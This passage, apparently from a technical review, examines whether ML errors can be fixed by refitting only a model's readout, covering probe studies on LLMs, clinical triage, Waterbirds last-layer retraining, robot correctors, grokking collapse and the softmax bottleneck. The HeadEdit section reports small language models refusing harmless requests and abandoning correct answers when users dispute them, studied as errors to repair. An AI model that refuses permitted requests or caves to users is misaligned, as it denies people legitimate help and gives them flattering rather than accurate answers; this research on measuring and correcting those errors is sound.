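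| Who leaves, Qwen3-14B | 79.2% right | 100% right | The best of many layers and word positions | Partial: candidate logits, no fitted constant |
| Repetitions, Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.88 off on average | 3.05 off on average | The final layer, at the end of the prompt | None |
| Causal direction, nine models | 35.0–52.5% right | 96.9–100% right | The best layer, at the end of the prompt | None |

A misplaced threshold is a likely cause of four models' low scores on causal questions. DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered Yes, so they scored exactly 47.5%, the share of questions whose correct answer was Yes. Mistral-7B answered Yes to 95% of the questions and Qwen2.5-72B to 92.5%. Ding and Zhang argue that a bias towards one answer can't explain the low scores because 47.5% of the correct answers were Yes, but that share doesn't rule out a bias in the models' answers. An attempt to fit a scale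 and a shift to another version of the questions produced a meaningless step function, so it can't serve as the missing baseline.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the errors of all nine models. Qwen2.5-7B answered Yes to 70% of the questions, so its threshold lay well inside the range of its margins, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on Yes and No cases) was only 51%. Its margin evidently ranked the questions poorly. The best probe for this model read layer 8, but a probe on its last layer was still 95.0% accurate on questions that agreed with common sense, so a refitted head is worth trying.

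Ding and Zhang also tried to show that the model's internal state can produce correct answers. They took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong and replaced its last-layer state with the state from a similar commonsense question that it had got right. The answer was then correct in 57.1% of cases, compared with 31.0% when they inserted a state from a random question. But no layer comes after the last one, so the model gives the answer to the other question. The experiment therefore measures how often the two questions had the same answer, not what the original state contained.

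The counting study is better evidence for a new head, because its probe reads the final-layer state that the model's own head uses. Khoshnoodi and Bargal trained the probe on 1,000 clips with 1 to 20 repetitions and tested it on clips from other videos. With shuffled labels, a probe for a second model, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, had an average error of 6.57, no better than guessing. The probes' advantage over the models' answers was even larger on artificial clips that all lasted four seconds, so that clip length couldn't indicate the count. On these clips, the error for Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 7.77 with the model's own answers to 0.59 with the probe.

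It is less certain what kind of head this requires. Among the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL-8B most often gave "fifteen" the highest score, whatever the true count. A fixed advantage for one word is like a misplaced threshold, but with twenty possible answers, and adding a fitted constant to each number's score might remove it. The researchers didn't try this. The model's ordinary answers were so poor that always answering "10" would have reduced the average error from 7.88 to 5.0. Changing the readout could clearly improve the answers, but the study doesn't show how much of the improvement would require new directions.

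In the syntax study, the hard part is choosing between two nouns. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary, the nearer noun, is the one leaving, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. In one of the two test formats, Qwen3-14B was right on 95.8% of sentences of the first type but only 58.3% of the second. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model uses a shortcut at the output. A constant bonus for the nearer noun would produce the same pattern, and subtracting it might help. Checking this would require subtracting the second noun's score from the first's and measuring how well the difference separates the two types of sentence.

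The intermediate measurement applies the model's own head to every layer and keeps the best result. For Qwen3-14B this gave 79.2%, the same as the model's answers, so applying the existing head to a different layer doesn't improve accuracy. Replacing the head might still not be enough, because the probe combined states from the two nouns and the verb, which a final head doesn't receive. In the smaller models, the probe's success also depended on having seen the verbs in training. Only the probe for the 14B model still worked on the second type of sentence when the verb was new.

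### The clinical study

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of gap in medical triage. Qwen2.5-7B was given 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which 144 described a hazard that required urgent action. The model's replies flagged 65 of these hazards (45.1%). A linear probe on the layer 23 state, averaged over the whole prompt, had an AUC of 98.2%.

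Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, which they get by subtracting the share of hazards the model caught (45.1%) from the probe's AUC. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an AUC averages over all thresholds and the 45.1% comes from a single one. The model also correctly passed 84.4% of the harmless cases. If its decisions came from a normally distributed score, those two rates would correspond to an AUC of about 73%, and the gap between the two AUCs would be nearer 25 points.

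Two further problems make the gap smaller or less certain. The researchers used a keyword search to decide whether a reply had flagged a hazard, and refining the search raised the share of hazards counted as caught from 45.1% to 72.9%. The hazards also came mostly from cases written by physicians. Of these 200 cases, 132 were hazards, compared with 12 of the 200 real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of a case would therefore have an AUC of 83%. The actual probes were above 95% in every layer, including the earliest, as one would expect if differences in style helped them.

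The study then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the model's internal activations.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting medical concepts in a second model, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting features found by a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Moving the state at layer 22 towards that of caught hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
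| Adding a steering vector at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. In Steerling-8B, setting random concepts worked about as well as setting medical ones. The steering vector did best, but it left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. This result may be too favourable, because the researchers tested the vector on the same hazards they used to calculate it. The counts also leave out false alarms. A method that called every case a hazard would correct all 79 misses and lose none of the hazards already caught.

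Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods can't correct a model's errors even when its internal knowledge is near-perfect. Their experiments support this for the four kinds of steering they tried. All four altered the representation, so none changed only the readout. The study also has no margin baseline, because the model wrote free text instead of giving a yes/no answer whose margin the researchers could have recorded.

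The readout-only alternative would be to let the probe itself flag hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest doing this to select cases for human review, but they didn't test the probe as a replacement for the model's decision. A fair test would fit the probe to the physicians' cases and score it on the real messages, although these contain only 12 hazards, too few for a precise result.

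## When has changing only the readout been enough?

The best-known success is in image classification, where networks often rely on *spurious correlations*. These are patterns that accompany the label in the training data but don't determine it, such as the water behind most photographs of ducks. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) removed much of this reliance by refitting only the last layer.

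### Birds and backgrounds

Their main test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the type of bird in 4,555 training images, which form two majority groups of 3,498 and 1,057. The other 240 form two minority groups of 184 and 56. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but on none of the minority ones, so its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, would be 0%.

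An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When the same birds appeared on a plain grey background, it reached 93.7%. Another network, trained only on images with matching backgrounds, scored 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% without them. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start scored only slightly higher, at 95.5%. All of these networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds, although some of that ability may have come from their earlier training on ImageNet.

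The correction, *deep feature reweighting*, has four steps:

1. Train the whole network as usual, without any information about groups.
2. From held-out images with known backgrounds, keep the whole smallest group and draw equally many images from each of the others.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new linear head to the frozen features of this balanced set.
4. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the weights.

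The balanced set has few examples relative to the 2,048 features, so a linear head could easily overfit it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. They repeated the test on three other datasets.

| Dataset | Spurious correlation | Worst group, before / after | Average, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird and background | 74.9% / 92.9% | 98.1% / 94.2% |
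| CelebA | Blond hair and gender | 46.9% / 88.3% | 95.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction and words such as "never" | 65.9% / 74.7% | 82.8% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity and mentions of demographic groups | 55.6% / 70.1% | 92.1% / 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, and with that weighting the old head was better on all four datasets. The size of the readout gap therefore depends on the mixture of cases used to measure it. The old Waterbirds head suited data in which 95% of backgrounds match the bird, and it had a large gap only when all groups counted equally.

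Group DRO trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups with the highest loss. It reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the same datasets. It did slightly better than the new head on two of them, but it needs group labels for the entire training set.

### Better features or better balance?

Later work found that refitting the last layer on held-out data sometimes improved worst-group accuracy even when that data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that two known effects combined to produce the improvement. In *neural collapse*, the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class average, which the majority group dominates. Features of held-out images don't collapse, so the new last layer would be trained on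 groups that are still spread out. Gradient descent would then move the layer towards the decision boundary farthest from the nearest examples, which under some conditions also has the best worst-group accuracy.

The experiments didn't support this explanation. On the same four datasets, the features had not collapsed after three times the usual number of training steps, and the refitted heads were still far from the predicted boundary after ten times the usual number. The distance between a group and the boundary was also a poor predictor of the group's test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

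Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out sets, keeping the amount of data fixed. Refitting clearly beat ordinary training on all the data only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On the standard datasets, refitting without any balancing was either worse than ordinary training or about the same.

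The earlier successes had involved some hidden balancing of groups. One refitted the Waterbirds head on validation images, which are more balanced than the training images. Another, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first model assigned to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Minority examples tend to have a low p, so this weighting balances the groups without using group labels.

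The gain from refitting therefore depends on using better-balanced data, and it comes from the new head weighting the features differently. Ordinary training at the same group ratio gave similar worst-group accuracy, so refitting the last layer is not inherently better at removing a bias. Its advantage is that only the held-out examples need balancing. Hill and colleagues do not explain exactly how the new head reweights the features, or why ordinary training learns features of the bird when the background predicts the label so well.

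Discarding majority examples is a wasteful way to balance a small set. One can instead keep them all and multiply the loss on each minority example by a weight ρ. The usual choice is the ratio of the class sizes, r, but Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, showed that this is too small when the number of features d is not far below the number of examples n. For squared loss and two normally distributed classes, the weight that gives both classes the same error is

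ρ = r + (r − 1)·δ/(2π − δ), with δ = d/n and r = (1 − π)/π

where π is the minority's share. For a minority of 20% and five examples per feature, ρ is 7, compared with a class ratio of 4. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the formulas of Stromberg and colleagues give an error of 5.5% with this weight and 9.1% after discarding majority examples.

The formula requires δ to be below 2π, which means having more than d/2 minority examples, or more than 1,024 for 2,048 features. With fewer, no weight can equalise the two errors in this setting, which has no penalty on the size of the head's weights.

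### Robot actions

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In *ReRead*, Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a corrector to adjust the actions of three frozen policies on simulated two-armed tasks. Each policy proposes the next 32 actions, and the robot carries out 20 of them before the policy plans again. The corrector takes the proposed actions and the keys and values from the policy's attention modules, for the current decision and the two before it. Keys determine which positions attention selects, and values are what it retrieves from them. The corrector receives no images and outputs a change to add to the proposed actions.

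Let A* be the action of an expert, A⁰ the policy's proposal and Z everything the corrector receives. For squared error, the best prediction from Z is the average expert action given Z, written m. The error of the proposal then splits into two parts:

E‖A* − A⁰‖² = E‖A* − m‖² + E‖m − A⁰‖²

There is no cross term because Z determines m − A⁰, while A* − m averages to zero for every value of Z. Su and colleagues call the first part the *representation error* and the second the *readout gap*. Because m comes from an unrestricted decoder, their readout gap also includes the encoding gap, unlike the readout gap in the three-part split of log loss.

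Suppose that for some Z the expert's action has an average of 4 and a variance of 1, and the policy proposes 1. The expected squared error is 1 + 9 = 10. A trained corrector that changes the action to 3.5 reduces the error to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, which removes 8.75 of the 9 units in the readout gap. No corrector can remove more than 9, because no function of Z has a lower error than m. Apart from sampling noise, a corrector's improvement on new data is therefore a lower bound on the readout gap, and its remaining error is an upper bound on the representation error.

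On 22 held-out expert recordings from the 11 hardest tasks, the policy Fast-WAM had an error of 19.74 × 10⁻⁴. A corrector given the current keys and values lowered it to 7.61 × 10⁻⁴, and adding the two earlier decisions lowered it to 1.49 × 10⁻⁴. The readout gap was thus at least 61% of the error with current information and at least 92% with the history. Fast-WAM has no access to its earlier decisions when it acts, so the additional 31 points don't come from a fault in its own last step.

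Success rates in actual attempts rose less evenly. Each figure in the table comes from 550 attempts at the 11 tasks.

| Policy | Alone | With corrector |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | 50.0% | 73.5% |
| π0.5 | 30.4% | 43.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 73.5% | 81.5% |

For Fast-WAM, 27 of the 44 extra successes came from a single task, opening a microwave. On that task, π0.5's successes fell from 24 to 11 with the corrector. The large gain for LingBot-VLA may partly reflect a weak baseline, because the uncorrected policy's published success rates average 73% on the same tasks. Over all 50 tasks in the collection, Fast-WAM improved from 90.7% to 92.7%.

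The corrector has 198.5 million parameters, so it could have learned to improve actions without using the keys and values it receives. Su and colleagues tested a corrector of the same size that received neither, and it reached only 75.8% with Fast-WAM on the hard tasks. A task designed to require memory gives stronger evidence. The robot has to pick up a bottle, put it back and withdraw, and the images just before the grasp look like those just after the bottle is back in place. Fast-WAM succeeded in 1 of 50 simulated attempts without the corrector and 25 with it. On a real robot, the corrector raised the number of successes from 0 to 18 of 50. When the researchers swapped in the history from the opposite phase, the corrected action moved about a third of the way towards the action for that phase.

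### Refusals, tool calls and disputed facts

*HeadEdit*, the low-rank change to a language model's logits, needs no training by gradient descent. He et al. tested it on three kinds of mistakes: refusing harmless requests, calling an external tool unnecessarily, and abandoning a correct answer when the user disputes it. For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters on the same pairs of desirable and undesirable completions. The table gives accuracy. For refusals and tool calls, this also covers cases where refusing or calling the tool is right.

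| Task | Model | Original | HeadEdit | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Qwen3-4B | 57.0% | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| Tool use | Gemma 3 4B | 52.0% | 54.9% | 54.0% |
| Tool use | Llama 3.2 3B | 63.2% | 67.0% | 61.6% |
| Refusals | Qwen3-4B | 60.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| Refusals | Gemma 3 4B | 65.7% | 70.3% | 80.0% |
| Refusals | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.1% | 86.9% | 79.7% |
| Disputed facts | Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 47.1% | 53.0% |
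| Disputed facts | Gemma 3 4B | 25.3% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Disputed facts | Llama 3.2 3B | 42.7% | 49.4% | 61.0% |

HeadEdit improved all nine results and beat the adapters in five. The adapters did better on disputed facts with every model, so changing the network can be worth the extra training.

HeadEdit may have improved tool use partly by moving the decision threshold. Qwen3-4B originally called a tool in 97.8% of the cases that didn't need one and 99.7% of those that did. HeadEdit lowered the unnecessary calls to 52.9%, and the reported accuracy implies that necessary calls fell to about 81%. If the decision came from a normally distributed score, both pairs of rates would correspond to an AUC of about 0.7. This is a rough estimate, because the original model almost always called a tool, but it suggests the edit barely improved how the model ranks cases by their need for a tool. He and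 colleagues didn't compare HeadEdit with a fitted threshold on the model's own preference for calling a tool.

A linear probe on the final state of the prompt predicted, with an AUC of 0.939, whether a tool was necessary. By the formula in the previous section, a threshold on such a score would be right in about 86% of cases in a balanced set, while HeadEdit's best tool-use accuracy was 67.0%. A separate head for this one decision would therefore probably do better than HeadEdit.

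The experiments also show that a property can be decodable from directions that are unsuitable for editing. Large enough random sets of directions predicted behaviour fairly well, but changing the state along them had almost no effect. Among the original model's tool-use errors, HeadEdit repaired 56.8% of those where probes on the full state and on the eight edited directions were both right, and 16.0% of those where both were wrong.

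Side effects were mostly small. On two tests of mathematics and science, four of six results for Qwen3-4B stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the original. The edit for disputed facts lowered the mathematics score by 5.2 points and raised the science score by 3.8.

### A head that broke in one training step

Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, studied one-layer transformers that learn to add two numbers modulo 113, training them on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. Such networks first memorise the training pairs and only much later start answering new ones correctly, which is known as *grokking*. The researchers trained the hidden matrices with Muon, a recent algorithm whose step size barely depends on the size of the gradient, and the token vectors and head with AdamW, a more common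 algorithm. More than 10,000 steps after grokking, accuracy suddenly collapsed.

To find the cause, Janati and colleagues swapped the network's heads from just before and just after a damaging step. With the old head, the new representations still gave 91 to 100% accuracy on unseen pairs in all five runs, whereas accuracy with the new head was between 1 and 66%. They also fitted new linear heads to collapsed networks, using only the training pairs.

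| Run | Collapsed network's own head | New linear head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.9% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 32.1% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 18.1% | 100% |

The new heads can't have learned modular addition by themselves. With the same fitting procedure, they reached at most 0.23% on untrained networks and 1.12% on networks that had only memorised the training pairs.

The damage had a simple form. Before the collapse, the average representation μ had become very large. If a training step changes the head by ΔW, the logits for a representation h change by

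ΔW·h = ΔW·(h − μ) + ΔW·μ

The last term is the same for every input, so it adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each of the 113 answers. Adding this term alone to the old logits reproduced the collapsed accuracy to within 0.33 percentage points, and removing it from the new logits restored accuracy to 87–100%. The failure was therefore close to a misplaced threshold, but with 113 answers. Adjusting 113 constants would have repaired most of it, compared with training 14,464 weights for a whole new head.

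Rounding errors in the gradient of the loss contributed to the failure. With more accurate arithmetic from step 6,000 onward, none of the five runs collapsed by step 100,000. Janati and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the growing representations from those of AdamW's record of earlier gradients.

When Janati and colleagues normalised the representations, four new runs collapsed even with accurate arithmetic, and this time the harmful updates were to the token vectors. New linear heads recovered 17.4%, 64.9%, 93.8% and 2.7%, so they could largely repair only one of the four networks. The researchers add that a different fitting method might recover more, and that they don't know what happens after step 100,000. They also note that networks trained entirely with AdamW can collapse, so the problem may not be specific to Muon.

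### A separate threshold for each group

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) compared new thresholds with a retrained representation. Its classifiers use *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of labels that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%. Each candidate label gets a score, with less plausible labels scoring higher. The threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of the correct labels' scores on a calibration set, and the classifier returns every label that scores at or below it.

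An ordinary head on features from the image network CLIP covered 89% of all Waterbirds test images, but only 50.9% of the worst group. That group made up 2.5% of the calibration set, so 91% coverage on the other groups is enough for a total of 90%. The same head covered 85.4% of the worst group when each group had its own threshold.

Octadion and colleagues also retrained a whole ResNet-50 with three objectives, the best of which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 51.6% to 73.8%. Worst-group coverage differed between the three networks by 24.9 percentage points with one shared threshold, but by only 0.4 with separate thresholds. On frozen ResNet-50 features, separate thresholds alone raised the coverage of an ordinary head by 30.6 points.

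Octadion and colleagues acknowledge that separate thresholds succeed partly by design, because the method sets each group's threshold to reach the target coverage. Coverage is also easier to achieve than accuracy. Waterbirds has only two labels, so a set containing both always includes the correct one but gives the user no information. For the CLIP head, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. Retraining improved the model's top prediction, which separate thresholds don't do.

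The method also requires the background of each new image. In 30 of 34 comparisons, using a probe to predict the background from the features gave worst-group coverage within 2 points of the result with true backgrounds.

### What the successes have in common

In these cases the network had already learned the feature that the decision needed. Kirichenko and colleagues tested cases where it might not have, using artificial images whose top half showed a 0 or a 1. The bottom half showed one item from a harder pair: 7 or 9, coat or dress, car or truck. The label depended on the bottom half, but in one version of the training data the top half always agreed with the label. All three networks trained on that version had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. New heads fitted to balanced data still distinguished the digits and the clothes well, but not the vehicles. When the top half disagreed with the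 label in 1% of the training images, new heads came close to the best possible accuracy on all three pairs.

A feature can also be present but too weak for a new readout to use fully. ImageNet classifiers tend to classify objects by texture, and an ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of the cases where the two conflicted. Refitting its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. The next section describes medical images on which last-layer retraining failed.

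The old readout had also usually been fitted to a different target or mixture of cases. The Waterbirds head was trained on birds against matching backgrounds, the shared conformal threshold was set on a pool with few minority images, and the YES/NO threshold of Qwen3-0.6B came from training to predict text in general. The modular addition networks are an exception because their heads had the right target until a faulty step moved them. If the old head was fitted well to the same kind of cases as the new one, refitting gains little, as Hill and colleagues found with unbalanced held-out data.

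Finally, the researchers had clean data for the correction, though often not much. HeadEdit improved Qwen3-4B's handling of refusals with 50 pairs of completions, and the gain became more stable at about 400 to 550 pairs. The heads for modular addition needed only the original 3,830 training pairs. Training the robot corrector was far more demanding. Su and colleagues used demonstrations of all 50 tasks and about 93 hours of GPU time.

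## When does the representation itself have to change?

The clearest recent case in which a new head was not enough is Chen and colleagues' comparison of the 26 letter rows with LoRA adapters, because they trained both on the same data. Each prompt gave Qwen3.5-9B some context, a question and a list of lettered options, and the letter with the highest logit was the model's decision. The adapters had about 40 million values, nearly 400 times as many as the letter rows. The table gives results for the broader training mixture.

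| Test | Original model | New head | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of decision, written and checked by AI models | 52.5% | 52.2% | 66.1% |
| Human-labelled questions from new sources | 69.4% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Four workflows, labelled by an AI model | 63.5% | 64.9% | 72.2% |
| Thirteen public tasks | 73.7% | 73.8% | 71.6% |

Before rounding, the head lost 0.2 points on the new kinds of decision, while the adapters gained 13.6. On the human-labelled questions, the head gained 0.1 points and the adapters gained 5.6. The adapters did worse than the original model only on the public tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to unstable results across random seeds on some of those tasks.

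Poor training probably doesn't explain the head's failure. Chen and colleagues tried 120 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and training length for the head, but only one fixed recipe for the adapters. Across all 120, the head's accuracy on the validation questions levelled off near 72.8%, compared with 71.8% for the original model and 77.1% for the adapters. The head mainly corrected the model's confidence. On one set of questions, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.1 to 4.3 percentage points, but dividing the original logits by a fitted temperature reduced it nearly as much, to 6.5 points.

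The head may have had little to learn because the letters have no fixed meaning. "A" can stand for "positive" in one prompt and "refund" in the next, and Chen and colleagues also shuffled the options during training. The head's row for "A" therefore can't learn anything about sentiment or refunds. It can only detect whether the network has already selected option A. If the final state represented the verdict and the option order separately, the correct letter would depend on a combination of the two, much as in the exclusive-or example, and a linear head couldn't compute it.

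Chen and colleagues conclude that the frozen features limit accuracy on new tasks. Their evidence is strong for linear heads on this model. But they tested only one model this way and no nonlinear head, so they can't tell whether the features have lost the information or encode it in a form that a linear head can't read.

They also describe their training as an adaptation of the "readout", but by this they mean the whole single pass from prompt to decision, including every layer, not just the head. Their point is that training added little new knowledge. In an earlier series of models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, accuracy before this training was 76 to 97% of accuracy after it. That comparison overstates what the models already knew, because it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Better evidence is that one sixteenth of the training data produced 62 to 88% of the gain in the four models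 where they tested this. Evidently, a model can need very little training and still need that training to change the layers below the head.

### Twenty more heads

Nonlinear heads can reach a limit too. Six, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *RAGCompass*, which studies a system that chooses between search methods. For each question, five methods each find five passages, and the system chooses which set to give to a language model that writes the answer. A small network called a reranker reads the question with one set at a time, and its logit for "yes" is that set's score. The researchers first fine-tuned the reranker to predict how good the resulting answers would be, then froze it and fitted a two-layer transformer head that compares the vectors of all five sets.

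The measure of success was the F1 score of the answers, which here reflects their overlap with reference answers. Always using the best single search method gave 0.278, the reranker's own scores gave 0.341, and the new head gave 0.355. About twenty other designs on the same frozen vectors, with different depths, losses and ways of pooling, got no higher than about 0.353. Training the reranker and the head together reached 0.362 at best, but a joint run averaged over three seeds gave 0.352. After the first round of fine-tuning, neither a different head nor more training of the network helped much.

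An early version of the system gives a more direct comparison of frozen and trained features. It put all five sets into one prompt and used a linear head on the final state. With the network frozen, the F1 score was 0.274, slightly worse than always using the best single method. Training the network as well raised the score to 0.286, a small difference but larger than the variation between seeds.

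A linear probe on the later reranker's vectors did worse (0.306) than one given only the five scores (0.342). Six and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores already contain all the linearly accessible information. But each score is a linear function of the reranker's final state, so if the first probe was given that state, it should have done at least as well as the second when fitted well. The five vectors for a question had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, which may have made the useful differences between them hard to learn.

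### Skin lesions and coloured patches

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues to a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. In the training data, 46% of the benign images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. For validation and testing, the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group.

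| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

On images without patches, the new head recognised far more of the malignant lesions but misclassified many more of the benign ones. The average accuracy across the two groups rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, so on these images the correction had mostly the same effect as moving the decision threshold.

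The large gain on pasted patches is suspicious. Pasting a patch onto a malignant image barely changed the original network's accuracy, although a network that took patches as a sign of a benign lesion should have done worse. With the new head, the network recognised malignant lesions much better with a pasted patch than without one. The validation images used to fit this head included 60 malignant lesions with pasted patches, while the patches on benign images were real. The head may therefore have learned to treat signs of pasting as evidence of malignancy.

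Le and colleagues also mapped the image regions that individual neurons respond to. Some neurons responded to the lesion, some to the patch, and some to the lesion unless a patch was present. They argue that last-layer retraining can't separate the two signals in a mixed neuron. It can't do so using that neuron alone, but a linear head can sometimes use other neurons to cancel the unwanted signal, as it can with overlapping features in superposition. The researchers concede that the problem may be the fitting method instead of the representation. They had at most 240 images for fitting weights on 2,048 features, and the method set 96% of those weights to zero. More labelled images might have produced a better head without changing the network.

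### The softmax bottleneck

A linear head that has to give probabilities to many outputs has a further limit, and retraining the network doesn't remove it. Imagine a table with one row for every context and one column for every token, where each entry is the log-probability of that token in that context. If H holds the final states, with d numbers each, the table of logits is H·W_Uᵀ. Its *rank*, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. Softmax then subtracts one number from each row, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, which can raise the rank by at most 1:

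rank(table of log-probabilities) ≤ d + 1

For Qwen3-0.6B, the table of log-probabilities can have a rank of at most 1,025, although it has 151,669 columns. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that if the table of true log-probabilities has a higher rank than a model's table can have, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful its layers are.

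The smallest example has d = 1 and three words, a, b and c. In every context,

log p(a) − log p(b) = h(w_a − w_b)

log p(a) − log p(c) = h(w_a − w_c)

Suppose that in one context a is twice as likely as b and exactly as likely as c. Then h can't be zero, so w_a must equal w_c. The head then gives a and c equal probabilities in every other context too, even one where a should be twice as likely as c. No change to the network's layers can help as long as h remains a single number.

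The remedy is a wider state or a nonlinear head. Yang and colleagues proposed a *mixture of softmaxes*, which computes several vectors from the final state, turns each into probabilities with the same word vectors, and takes a weighted average. Averaging the probabilities removes the limit on the rank, but averaging the vectors first would not. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the mixture reduced perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per word) from 57.3 to 54.4. Yang and colleagues trained the whole network with the new head, so this result doesn't show how well the head would work on frozen states.

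The bottleneck doesn't matter for most repairs. A table with 26 columns can't have a rank above 26, so the bottleneck can't explain why the letter head failed on states with 4,096 numbers. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) shows that even over a full vocabulary, a state of two numbers is enough to give any chosen token the highest score and the right probability. One way is to place the token vectors around a circle and point the state at the chosen token's vector. But a narrow state can't also get the probabilities of all the other tokens right.

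It is uncertain whether real text needs a high rank. Yang and colleagues thought it does because word choice depends so much on context. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports that its sample of natural text had a good low-rank approximation, which the transformer did not fully use. The paper leaves open whether this would hold for more text.

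The head also affects how the layers below it learn. The gradient of the log loss that reaches the final state is

∂loss/∂h = W_Uᵀ(p − y)

where p contains the predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. (The loss here is in nats.) In several families of language models, Godey and Artzi found that 95 to 99% of the length of p − y lay in directions that this multiplication removes. Much of this loss is unavoidable, since a change in h can only move the logits in d directions.

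To measure the effect on training, Godey and Artzi built models with the same layers and narrowed only the head. A model with a head of rank 4,096 needed about one sixteenth as much text as one with a head of rank 32 to reach the same loss. Narrow heads can also express less, so this result alone doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. To address this, they invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. States of two numbers would be enough to predict it almost perfectly, but a transformer with states of 576 numbers failed to learn it when there were 131,072 symbols.

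### How fine-tuning can damage good features

When frozen features suit a task, retraining the network may not improve accuracy, even on familiar data. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) tested classifiers that were written by a language model, need no gradient descent and run on a frozen encoder. On 10 or 11 development datasets, with 512 to 8,192 labels, they were on average 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points more accurate than full fine-tuning and about 0.4 points more accurate than LoRA. Development datasets may favour the method. In comparisons with LoRA on only six datasets, the results varied too much to show that the frozen encoder was no worse.

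Retraining the representation can make a model less accurate on unfamiliar data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) traced this to the head from which training starts. They studied a network that computes v·Bx, where B is a linear layer and v is a linear head. With squared error, the gradient for B is a sum over the training examples, and each example changes B only along its own input x. If no training input has a component in some direction, B stays the same in that direction while the head applied to its output changes.

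Suppose the network computes a single feature, z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, the head multiplies it by v, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained feature has b₁ = b₂ = 1, so it already equals the correct output and the right head is v = 1. In every training example, however, x₂ is 0, so training never changes b₂. It changes v and b₁ together until v·b₁ = 1. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant, which determines their final values.

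| v at the start | v at the end | b₁ at the end | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both outputs should be 1. All three networks are right on inputs like those in training, but only the one that started with the right head is right on the new input. When the head started out poor, training partly adjusted the feature to suit it, which is called *feature distortion*. Fitting the head alone would have reached v = 1 from any starting point, because b₁ would have stayed at 1.

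Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result. When the pretrained features are perfect and the new data extend beyond the directions of the training data, fine-tuning from a random head has a positive error on the new data throughout training, so stopping early can't eliminate it. A head fitted to the frozen features has no error. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better than the fitted head on data like the training data, because it can correct the features there.

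They then trained image networks on six datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. For example, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object.

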